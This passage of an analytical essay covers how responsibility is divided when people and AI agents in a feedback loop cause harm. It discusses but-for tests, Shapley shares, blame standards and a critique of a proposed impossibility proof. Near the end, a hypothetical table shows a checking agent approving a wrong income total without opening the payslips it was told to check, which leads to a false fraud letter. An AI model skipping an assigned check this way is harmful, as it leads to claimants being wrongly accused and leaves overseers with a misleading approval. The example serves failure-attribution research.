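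Other loops have too many equilibria. If we remove the 1 from the example, leaving *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*, every number is a solution, and an error of any size persists. The policing urn behaves similarly when two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, because any division of patrols reproduces itself on average. A loop can also have two equilibria. Suppose caseworkers check carefully while flags are rare but stop checking once flags are common. The office might then settle at either a low error or a high one, and a single bad month could move it permanently from the low error to the high one. We could not determine from the equilibrium equations alone which one the office reached, so the inquiry would need the office's history after all.

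Changing one part of a loop can remove its equilibrium. Suppose both links pass on the whole error, but an auditor removes half of the agent's previous error at each update. The error then settles at 2. Without the auditor, the equilibrium model has no solution, but the unrolled model still gives the error at any date. Starting from 1 in January, the error would have reached 12 by December. Bongers and colleagues give an abstract example of the same difficulty, in which fixing one variable leaves equations that cannot all hold. The but-for test therefore needs a model that describes the loop as it was and still works after we change the action we are asking about.

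### Cutting one link at a time

With the original numbers, the agent's error settles at 2.78, of which 1 point is its own and the loop adds the other 1.78. The vendor could have prevented this excess by training the agent on an independent random sample of claims. The caseworkers could also have prevented it by judging each claim before looking at its score, if the office had let them.

| What changes | Agent's error | Reduction |
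|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.78 | – |
| The vendor stops using the caseworkers' findings | 1 | 1.78 |
| The caseworkers stop relying on the scores | 1 | 1.78 |
| Both | 1 | 1.78 |
| The agent has no error of its own to begin with | 0 | 2.78 |

The but-for effect of the vendor's link is 1.78, and so is that of the caseworkers' link. They add up to 3.56, twice the excess they are supposed to explain, because the excess exists only while both links are working. Removing either one therefore removes all of it.

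If a forest is so wet that it burns only when there is both lightning and a match, the but-for test makes each responsible for the entire fire, so their separate effects add up to more than the total. The same is true of each majority voter in a 6–5 vote. In a dry forest, where either the lightning or the match would have been enough, the separate effects add up to nothing. Effects can therefore fail to add up to the total without any feedback. In a loop that runs through two parties, they must fail to, at least for the part of the error that the loop adds, because either party could remove all of that part by breaking the loop.

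The excess required both the vendor's updates and the caseworkers' reliance on the scores, so the caseworkers cannot defend themselves by pointing to the updates. Each link passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, so there is no need to choose between the more elaborate definitions. Whether the people behind those links are to blame also depends on their knowledge and control.

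The two effects are equal only because we measured them by the agent's error. Claimants are harmed by the error in the caseworkers' findings, which settles at 2.22. If the vendor stops using those findings, the agent's own error still contributes 0.8 to the caseworkers' error, which therefore falls by 1.42. If the caseworkers stop relying on the scores, their error falls by the full 2.22. An inquiry should therefore decide which harm it is explaining before it compares the parties.

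Smaller changes can have large effects too. If the caseworkers picked up only half as much of the agent's error, the loop gain would fall to 0.32 and the agent's error would settle at 1.47, removing nearly three-quarters of the excess. Halving the vendor's link would have the same effect, but halving both would bring the error down only to 1.19, because the first change would already have removed most of the excess.

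Given a good enough model of a loop, we can identify each causal link and calculate what would have happened without it. But we cannot work out from the separate effects how many of the 1.78 points belong to the vendor and how many to the caseworkers. We need a further rule to divide them. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proposes a proof that some loops leave responsibility unassigned, and the fact that the separate effects do not add up matters to that proof too.

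## Dividing an outcome among the people and agents who produced it

In the worked loop, cutting either link removes all 1.78 points that the loop adds to the agent's error, so an inquiry cannot use the separate effects as shares, because they would count the same 1.78 points twice. The usual rule for dividing a joint effect is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. A party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

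### An equal split and what it depends on

The vendor's link and the caseworkers' link can be added in either order. Whichever comes first adds nothing, because the loop isn't closed yet, and the second adds 1.78. Each link's share is its average over the two orders, (0 + 1.78)/2, or 0.89.

For *n* parties, let *v*(*S*) be the effect when only the parties in group *S* play their part, and let *s* be the number of parties in *S*. The share of party *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that leaves *i* out, of

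[*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parties in *S* join before *i*.

The Shapley value is popular because of a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates the theorem, which shows that only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. Under *efficiency*, the shares add up to the whole effect. Under *symmetry*, parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share. Under *contribution monotonicity*, a party's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more. Efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the shares in the worked example, where the two links add the same amounts and so split the total of 1.78 equally.

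The split depends on choices the inquiry makes before calculating it. For example, if the inquiry measures the error in the caseworkers' findings instead of the agent's error, the caseworkers' share is 1.51 and the vendor's is 0.71.

Each party's share also depends on how the inquiry lists the parties. Suppose the vendor's link needs both an engineer who chooses the examples and an official at the agency who sends them. If the inquiry counts these two separately, it divides the 1.78 points in the agent's error three ways, at 0.59 each. The caseworkers' share falls from a half to a third, even though nothing about the office has changed.

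### Why equal shares need not mean equal blame

Symmetry depends only on what each link adds to the error. The calculation leaves out the fact that the vendor chose where its examples came from, while the caseworkers could not choose to work without scores. Ye similarly argues that records of who influenced what in joint work cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

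A party's share can even rise because it behaved sensibly. Suppose we mark the office out of 10 for how well it handles claims:

| | Caseworker relies on the scores | Caseworker re-checks every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | 10 | 6 |
| Faulty agent | 2 | 4 |

If the caseworker relies on the faulty agent, the office falls 8 points short of its best. She could have gained 2 points by re-checking every claim, but with a sound agene she could have gained nothing by changing her conduct, so her Shapley share of the shortfall is (2 + 0)/2, or 1. If she does re-check every claim, the shortfall drops to 6. She can no longer gain anything by changing alone, but with a sound agent she could gain 4 points by going back to relying on it. Her share is now (0 + 4)/2, or 2, which is double what it was because she adapted to a fault in someone else's product.

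Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it understood its partner correctly. They also proved that no rule can avoid this problem if it also divides the whole shortfall, blames equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to parties that add nothing. An agency that disciplined caseworkers according to their Shapley shares could therefore teach them to trust a faulty agent.

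### Following one changed decision

Investigators of a single case usually start from one decision and ask what would have happened if it had been different. The total effect of that change can be misleading. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved a patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to override it, even if the recommended treatment was no better.

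Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these routes in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In one of their simulated cases, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation at step 10, the clinician accepted the recommendation, and the treatment failed. The method runs as follows:

1. Take the record of the case and infer which chance events could have produced it.
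2. Change one action. Here the clinician overrides the AI and gives vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Keep the chance events the same, and let the patient, the clinician and the AI respond from then on. The change in the outcome is the total counterfactual effect.
3. Restore the original action, but make the clinician and the AI take the later actions they took in the changed run. The difference from what really happened is the part of the effect that runs through later choices.
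4. Subtract this part from the total. What remains is the part that runs through the patient's state.
5. Use the Shapley value to divide the part that runs through later choices between the clinician and the AI.

Overriding the AI would have had an 82% chance of saving the treatment. The later responses of the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of this effect, and the patient's state accounts for 54.4%.

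These percentages depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the new drug would have worked only in combination with the different care that followed it. Our method changes the later care first, which alone would have achieved nothing, so we would attribute the whole effect to the patient's state. If we changed the patient's state first, we would attribute the whole effect to the later care instead. If we measure each part separately against the real case, the two do not generally add up to the total. The same problem arose when we cut one link of the office's loop at a time.

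Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the results to refine blame. We may expect a clinician to foresee what a drug will do to a patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI will respond afterwards. They say the clinician receives 73.5% of the blame for the decision if we leave out the AI's responses. This is fairer than ignoring foreseeability, but it assumes that blame is proportional to effect and that the clinician should have overridden the AI on the evidence available at the time. The simulation supports neither assumption. No one has to take on the other 26.5% either, because responsibility has no fixed total.

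Further simulations give another reason not to read these shares as blame. The more readily the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations, the less of the effect ran through the clinician's later choices, and none did if the clinician never overrode the AI. By this measure, a caseworker who confirms every flag contributes very little through her later choices, though we might blame her more than a colleague who sometimes checks.

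The method also treats each party's way of deciding as fixed. The clinician and the AI react to new situations, but neither learns from them. In the benefits office, however, both the agent and the caseworkers change over the year. An inquiry could treat the vendor's file of examples and the caseworkers' standards as part of the state of the world, but much of the drift would then count as a change in circumstances rather than the result of anyone's later choices.

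### Measuring a party against what it should have done

All these calculations compare what happened with an alternative that somebody has to choose. The shares of 0.89 come from comparing each link with no link. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, instead compare each party with one that does its best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars reach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Although both cars did the same thing, the first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was more able to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*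 (2026) compares what happened with actions that experts have marked as safe.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) base responsibility on expected conduct. They object that Shapley shares tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. In their framework, an AI system should always consider whether asking a human for help could prevent a mistake, and they hold it to that standard even when asking would have made no difference.

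A test of the framework used chest X-rays. An image-recognition model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and otherwise passed the image to a stronger model, which stood in for a doctor. The errors were then sorted by whether the stronger model would also have made them working alone and whether the first model had passed the image on.

| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible |
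|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |

In the 83 cases, asking the doctor would have changed nothing, so the failure to ask was not a cause under the but-for test. Qi and colleagues still count it against the AI and the designer. Since an AI system cannot bear blame, any blame would have to fall on the designer or on others who chose to use the rule.

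If we expected the AI to ask only when a doctor would do better, the designer would be responsible for 73 errors instead of 156. We can't determine the right standard from the X-rays, because it is a moral choice about how much of a doctor's time we should use on doubtful cases and how much risk patients should bear to save that time. The choice also affects what we can fairly expect of the human, since an agent that referred every doubtful claim to a caseworker might leave her even less than six minutes for each.

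We can apply such standards to the worked loop by counting only the error that a party adds by falling short of its standard. The shares below are rounded and given in points of the agent's error.

| What the inquiry expected | Vendor's share | Caseworkers' share | Excess left if everyone had met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party passes on any error | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Each passes on half as much as it did | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
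| The vendor passes on half as much, and the caseworkers do what they did | 1.31 | 0 | 0.47 |

The bottom row would suit investigators who think nobody could have resisted the scores' influence with six minutes per file. All three rows use the same model of the same loop, so choosing among them is a moral judgment, and an expert who reports only the shares makes that judgment without disclosing it.

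Courts sometimes make this choice openly. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) discusses cases in which governments sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smokers save health services money by dying early, but courts have usually refused to admit this defence. As a matter of policy, they compare the real world with one in which people live just as long but are healthier because they smoke less.

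### What the records cannot settle

Once people agree on a standard, they still have to work out what would have happened under it. As in the earlier medical example, even a randomized trial cannot settle this for one person, but it can set limits on the answer. In a simple example from Dawid and colleagues, a large, well-run trial finds that 30% of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away. How likely is it that the aspirin caused this?

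Of every 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, aspirin causes 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. If none of the 12 would recover with aspirin, it causes all 30. So if Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that aspirin caused her recovery is between 60% and 100%. If caseworkers confirmed 30% of claims with high scores and 12% of similar claims with low scores, we could say only that high scores caused at least 60% of the confirmations that followed them.

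A quantity is *identifiable* if every causal model that fits the data and our assumptions gives the same value for it. Ann's probability is not identifiable from the trial alone. To get single values for the sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues assumed noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means that people would rank the same by luck whatever treatment they got, so anyone lucky enough to recover without aspirin would also recover with it. Under this assumption, Ann's probability is exactly 60%.

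The 82% in the sepsis case and the shares calculated from it depend on the same assumption. The researchers repeated their wider set of simulations with five other ways of ranking the possible results and reached similar conclusions. This supports their choice of ranking, but no one can test the assumption itself from records of a patient's treatment.

One alternative is to report only what holds in every model that fits the data. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate a lower and an upper limit for each counterfactual probability, allowing for both limited data and the choice of causal model. They can then look for the smallest set of changes to decisions that would have led to a better outcome in all the models. This method also needs assumptions, including that seeing an outcome happen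 cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case. Without such restrictions, the limits are often close to 0 and 1, and the uncertainty compounds over a series of decisions.

An inquiry could also give each party the lowest share of blame that the evidence allows. Triantafyllou and colleagues name this approach after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, when the agents' behavior was uncertain, shares calculated from a best guess of that behavior typically gave an agent too much blame. The lowest-share approach never did, but it left more of the shortfall unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

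### When watching is not enough

An observer can identify some facts only by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that tries to tell from a user's choices whether the user is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but the system sees only the choices.

Suppose an option succeeds 75% of the time, but the user overlooks a fifth of the successes. The option then seems to succeed 60% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option does succeed 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no one can tell the two apart from their choices, however many are observed. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

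Confirmation bias is different, because the user discounts an option's failures more heavily the more they already believe in it. An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, since a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user reliably, or 27 if the observer let them choose freely. Forced failures do not help expose the user who overlooks successes, because that user sees every failure correctly. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

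These results come from mathematical models and simulations, with no human participants. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users and say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes.

A gentler option for the benefits office is the test suggested earlier, in which the caseworker judges old files without seeing the scores. If independent investigators have already settled those files, her answers would show whether she is too ready to see fraud, which the office's own records cannot show. But an inquiry that opens in December cannot test her judgment as it was in January, so the office would have to do such checks while the loop is still running.

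## A proposed proof that some loops leave responsibility unassigned

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga offered a proof that in some loops of humans and AI agents, an inquiry has no answer to find about who is responsible, however good the checks and records are. They argue that if the AI agents in a loop are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among the parties can meet all four conditions that any legitimate division should meet. They compare this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions, but they acknowledge that their result holds only within a specific model.

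### The four axioms

Take one kind of outcome, such as a false accusation. Let *r*ᵢ be the share of responsibility that goes to party *i*, which may be a person or an AI agent. Let *c*ᵢ be the party's causal effect, meaning how much its action changed the probability of the outcome compared with some alternative action. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of the outcome given what the party did and what it knew at the time. The axioms are:

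1. *Attributability*: only parties that made a causal difference are responsible. If *r*ᵢ > 0, then *c*ᵢ > 0.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: no party's share exceeds its predicted probability of the outcome. *r*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one party has a share that is not trivial. For some party, *r*ᵢ ≥ *t*, where *t* is a fixed minimum above zero.
4. *Completeness*: the shares account for all the responsibility. *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ = 1.

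Tibebu and Shemtaga base the second axiom on the principle that "ought implies can". They defend the fourth by arguing that if a system leaves responsibility unassigned, nobody can tell whether it has failed to find the responsible parties.

### From autonomy to a threshold

The proof uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. An action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it more than half as often as someone choosing at random. *Epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once we know the supervisor's beliefs. *Compound autonomy* is the product of the two.

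Executive and epistemic autonomy are multiplied because, in the model, an agent acts as the supervisor would some of the time and otherwise follows its own policy, which is based partly on private information. Suppose an agent has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85. An observer can predict the 0.70 of its behaviour that follows the supervisor, plus 0.15 of the remaining 0.30, for a total of 0.745. The unpredictable part is 0.30 × 0.85, or 0.255.

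Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and let *n* be the number of parties in the loop, both human and artificial. The proof then has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of outcome that only the parties in the loop affect. By Attributability, everyone else's share is zero.
2. To predict this outcome, each party has to predict what the AI agents in the loop will do. No party can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
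3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share exceeds 1 − Λ, so the *n* shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. By Completeness, the shares add up to 1. This is possible only if *n*(1 − Λ) is at least 1, which means that Λ is at most 1 − 1/*n*.

Above that threshold the axioms contradict one another, and 1 − *n*(1 − Λ) of the responsibility remains unassigned. If a system contains several mixed loops, the smallest one sets the threshold. The contradiction does not require Non-Vacuity. The last two steps are simple arithmetic, so the result depends on the axioms and the first two steps.

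The model also applies only to loops that settle down, as the office's does with a loop gain of 0.64. It treats people's ways of deciding as fixed during each period of analysis, so it leaves out the slow change in the caseworker's standards.

### A clinic and a trading system

Tibebu and Shemtaga use examples with invented figures. In a clinic, a diagnostic model passes its results to a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. The two AI agents have compound autonomies of 0.255 and 0.175, so Λ is 0.175. The other main example is a trading firm with ten people and eight AI agents. Its smallest mixed loop also has three parties. The threshold in both examples is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667.

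| System | Λ | Most that three parties can bear, 3(1 − Λ) | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.175 | 2.475 | Nothing |
| Trading system | 0.621 | 1.137 | Nothing |
| Trading system with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |

In a third example, officials review everything AI systems draft, but the AI systems get no feedback from the officials in the same round of decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an arrangement like this, which has no mixed loop, can satisfy the axioms no matter how autonomous its agents are.

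They also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five people and five AI agents. Responsibility was left over in every system above its threshold and in none below it. This result was certain in advance, because the formula for the leftover responsibility gives a positive number exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold. The researchers say the simulations check the model's internal consistency and do not show that it describes real systems.

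### Russian roulette

A woman loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man and pulls the trigger once, killing him. She is the only party whose action made a difference, so by Attributability and Completeness her share of the responsibility is 1. But given what she did and knew, the probability of his death was 1/6, so the Foreseeability Bound caps her share at 1/6. The axioms therefore contradict one another even in a case with no AI agent and no loop, and under the Foreseeability Bound at least five-sixths of the responsibility is left unassigned.

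The example contradicts the claim that systems without mixed loops can always satisfy the axioms. The Foreseeability Bound and Completeness conflict whenever a few parties cause something unlikely, as most accidents are. If the vendor, the manager and the caseworker each correctly put the chance of falsely accusing a given claimant at 5%, their shares can total at most 15%, even if the agent does exactly what its supervisor would do.

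The axioms conflict whenever an inquiry distinguishes more kinds of outcome than there are parties. For example, a claim in the benefits office can end in a justified accusation, a false accusation, a correct clearance or a missed fraud. Each party's predictions for these four outcomes add up to 1, so three parties' predictions add up to 3. But the axioms require the parties' predictions to add up to at least 1 for each kind of outcome, or at least 4 altogether. The inquiry could avoid the conflict by using a vaguer description, such as "the office closes a claim", which everyone can predict with near certainty. But nobody could tell from that description which precaution to take.

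*Brute Luck and Responsibility* (Vallentyne, 2010) makes the best philosophical case for a cap on responsibility. On Vallentyne's account, a person is responsible for an outcome only to the extent that their choice raised its chance and they believed that it would. Someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures one that was about to fail anyway. By this standard, the woman with the revolver is at most one-sixth responsible for the death. Vallentyne counts whatever a person is not responsible for as that person's luck, so no one needs to bear the other five-sixths. He also treats responsibility for the choice separately from responsibility for the outcome, and her responsibility for the choice would be the same if the chamber had been empty. The cap is defensible on these terms, but only if we give up Completeness.

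Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite the legal idea that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is assessed after the event. Once the man is dead from a gunshot, the probability that the shot killed him is practically 1, whatever the odds were before the woman fired.

Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, generally limits liability to a reasonable scope by using foreseeability to decide which harms a person has to answer for (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, *Towards Computational Foreseeability*). If a driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, we don't reduce the damages to 2% on the grounds that most drivers who run red lights hit nobody. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, Abungu (2026) expects AI developers to claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the particular way it came about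 was novel or complex. A numerical cap would also encourage this defence, because almost any harm is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, and a developer could therefore shrink its share by adding details.

We can take foresight into account without contradiction. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts from a measure on which a person's degree of blameworthiness is how much their action was predicted to raise the probability of the outcome, compared with an alternative action, reduced if the alternative would have required a sacrifice. The woman could have put the gun down without any sacrifice, so her degree is 1/6. This answer is complete because the measure doesn't require people's degrees to add up to one.

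Friedenberg and Halpern are mainly concerned with groups whose members could each truthfully say that they made no difference. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and does so too, so each one's individual degree of blameworthiness is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask how far the group could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. The group's degree of blameworthiness is high if coordination was easy and low if it was nearly impossible. The Shapley value is then used to divide this blameworthiness among the members. The benefits office's caseworkers are in a similar position to the fishermen, but the method allows each party only one action, so it would need to be extended before an inquiry could apply it to a year of monthly updates.

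### Three gaps in the proof

Even if we accept the axioms, the bound on prediction in the second step is wrong because it ignores how common the outcome is. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga start with a bound that adds a term for a person's information to the outcome's base rate, but the bound they use in the theorem omits the base rate. If we know nothing about what an agent will do, our best prediction is the base rate, not zero. In a loop of three parties where Λ is 0.9 and claimants come to harm 40% of the time, the theorem implies that 70% of the responsibility is unassignable. But each party can predict harm with a probability of about 0.4 just by knowing the office's record. If each made some difference, we can give each a third of the responsibility for harm, and a third for its absence, without breaking any of the axioms.

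The first step of the proof assumes that parties outside the loop have no effect on some outcome that the loop produces. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that changing an outsider's action leaves the loop's equations unchanged, but it can still change the inputs to those equations. In their clinic example, a third AI agent allocates resources and exchanges outputs with the treatment recommender. It is outside the physician's loop but can affect what happens there. In the benefits office, the manager is outside the loop if nothing in the loop changes the clearance target, but the target still determines how long caseworkers spend on each file. Such an outsider could bear some of the responsibility that the parties inside cannot.

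The claim that legitimate divisions always exist below the threshold has its own gap, because it assumes that the parties' predictions add up to at least 1. The proof shows only that no prediction exceeds 1 − Λ, so the clinic's total of 2.475 is a maximum. If all three parties put a patient's chance of dying at 2%, their shares add up to no more than 0.06. At least 94% of the responsibility for a death is then unassigned, even though the researchers classify the system as safely below the threshold. They justify the assumption with the NESS test, which identifies causes but doesn't set a minimum for anyone's predictions.

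So the axioms can conflict below the threshold and be satisfied above it. A company that calculated Λ for its own system would not learn whether anyone could be responsible for what the system did.

The total also includes shares for the AI agents. Two of the three parties in the clinic's loop are models, so if all three made equal predictions, the division that Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would give the models two-thirds of the responsibility. If only people can bear blame, the physician is the only eligible party. Her cap is 1 − 0.175, or 0.825, which leaves 17.5% unassigned. By the proof's reasoning, a loop with one person in it would fail at any level of autonomy above zero.

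### Why more parties raise the threshold

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two parties, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each new party can bear up to 1 − Λ of the responsibility. Adding parties therefore makes responsibility easier to assign, which is the opposite of what Thompson and others observed about many hands. In the trading system at 0.700, three parties can bear at most 0.900 in total, but four could bear 1.2. The firm could get back below the threshold by routing its decisions through one more person, even if that person understood no more than the others.

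Non-Vacuity limits this a little. If somebody must have a share of at least 0.2, then 1 − Λ must be at least 0.2, so the threshold never rises above 0.8 however many parties join. But the researchers do not specify the minimum share and note that it can be very small. They also suggest that organizations can allow their agents more autonomy by avoiding small mixed loops. One way is to stop agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions, which has other benefits. Just making the loop longer would satisfy the formula without giving anyone more knowledge or control.

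### Partial shares, pooled knowledge and coalitions

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that responsibility need not be fully allocated. If the shares only have to add up to some fraction *g*, the threshold becomes 1 − *g*/*n*, so the contradiction appears later but does not go away. The trading system at 0.700 would just pass if we required 90%. This reply still assumes a minimum total, which doesn't exist if blame has no fixed total, as the case of the two people pushing a car suggests.

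They add that the law rejects partial allocation, since joint and several liability makes each defendant fully liable for an indivisible harm. But if two defendants are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to two rather than one. The rule also concerns compensation, where completeness is reasonable, while a cap based on foresight has some appeal for blame. The proof gets its contradiction by applying both completeness and the cap to a single quantity.

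Another possible change is to cap the group's total responsibility by what its members could predict together. Tibebu and Shemtaga set this cap at the best individual prediction plus a bonus for pooling information. They say the contradiction survives at a higher threshold, but they give no formula for that threshold. Without the bonus, the group's cap is at most 1 − Λ, which is below 1 at any autonomy above zero, so the threshold would fall to zero instead of rising. The new threshold therefore depends on the size of the bonus, which they do not specify.

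They also argue that pooling knowledge cannot help with the part of an outcome that separate causal effects fail to explain. For a simple linear loop, they calculate this part as the loop gain divided by one minus the loop gain. In the office's loop, it comes to 1.78 points. The Shapley value split those same points equally with nothing left over, so an inquiry can fully allocate an outcome even when the separate effects don't add up to it.

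Tibebu and Shemtaga say the contradiction disappears if we require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as they think Ubuntu or Confucian ethics might. But they also assume that a party can foresee an outcome only if it affects that outcome. Outsiders with no effect would therefore still have a cap of zero, and the parties inside the loop would still fall short of full responsibility. Removing the contradiction would also require changing the Foreseeability Bound.

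Their preferred solution is to assign responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals, and they leave the details to a companion paper. This would suit a group that can deliberate and act, such as the agency, but a coalition of a caseworker, an agent and an outside vendor may be only a label for people and software that happened to affect one another. Somebody would still have to decide who apologises to the cleaner and who changes the updates.

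The argument still shows that if we insist nobody can be responsible for more than they could predict, some responsibility for improbable harms will go to no one. A loop can make this worse by making the agent harder to predict, so the knowledge condition for blame may fail more often. But the paper goes too far in concluding that explanations and audits cannot help unless the agent's autonomy falls. Under its definition, an explanation that lets a supervisor follow the agent's beliefs lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy, even if the agent is as free to act as before.

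### Gaps that need no loop

Other researchers have proved results about responsibility gaps that do not depend on a cap or a fixed total. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one. In one of their examples, launching Minuteman II nuclear missiles requires the President to give the order and then two officers to simultaneously turn keys 12 feet apart. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented the launch. If the country comes under attack and the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

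They prove that when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure avoids such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent can guarantee either outcome, though it need not always be the same agent. A dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee is a dictator in this sense, and remains responsible after handing it over. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a related result, that any procedure in which agents never share responsibility must also be an elected dictatorship.

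In the earlier *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees showed that in a large class of situations, procedures without a dictator can rule out gaps only if they allow different people to be responsible for different features of an outcome. Blaming the vendor for its choice of examples and a caseworker for a skipped phone call divides responsibility this way.

For a single flagged claim, the caseworker is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, since she can confirm it or clear it. If she falsely accuses the claimant, she is responsible, because clearing the claim would certainly have prevented the accusation. But suppose we ask who is responsible for a *wrong decision*, meaning either a false accusation or a missed fraud. One of her two options would have avoided it, but the file was too disorganized for her to tell which.

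Naumov and Tao compare this kind of position to drawing straws. Bob could have avoided the short straw by picking the other one, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible when he could not see which was short. They therefore hold an agent responsible only if the agent also knew how to prevent the outcome. The caseworker would have known how if she had had time to phone the employers before deciding. She had six minutes for the file, so she may be responsible for the accusation but not for getting the decision wrong.

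## What activity records can show about who caused a failure

An inquiry would check the office's records to find out whether the caseworker had time to phone the cleaner's employers. Software developers do a narrower version of this work when a team of AI agents fails at a task. They use a transcript of the agents' messages and actions to work out which agent to repair. In automatic failure attribution, another AI model reads the transcript and names the agent and the step at fault.

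### Two definitions of the step at fault

Most of this research looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success (the correction definition). *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable (the no-return definition). The two definitions can pick out different steps when someone had a later chance to catch a mistake.

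Suppose the benefits office divides its agent's work among three AI agents, which handle an honest claim like this:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | Collects five payslips from the claimant's employers |
| 2 | Records agent | Adds them up but counts one twice, so the total is more than the claimant declared |
| 3 | Checking agent | Has instructions to compare the total with the payslips, but approves it without opening them |
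| 4 | Letter agent | Sees only the approved total, and writes to the claimant alleging undeclared income |

Under the correction definition, step 2 is at fault, because a correct total would have prevented the letter. Under the no-return definition, step 3 is at fault, because the only agent left to act after it could not see the payslips. After step 2, the checking agent could still have found the error.

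Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one agent invents a fact and a later agent, whose job is to verify facts, fails to catch it. They attribute the failure to the verifier. Yet their formal definition ignores agents' jobs and depends only on whether any possible continuation would have succeeded. Under that definition, if the letter agent could have opened the payslips, failure would have become inevitable only at step 4, even though nobody had told that agent to check anything. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by also considering each agent's role. So even a definition meant for debugging depends on someone having already decided who had to check what.

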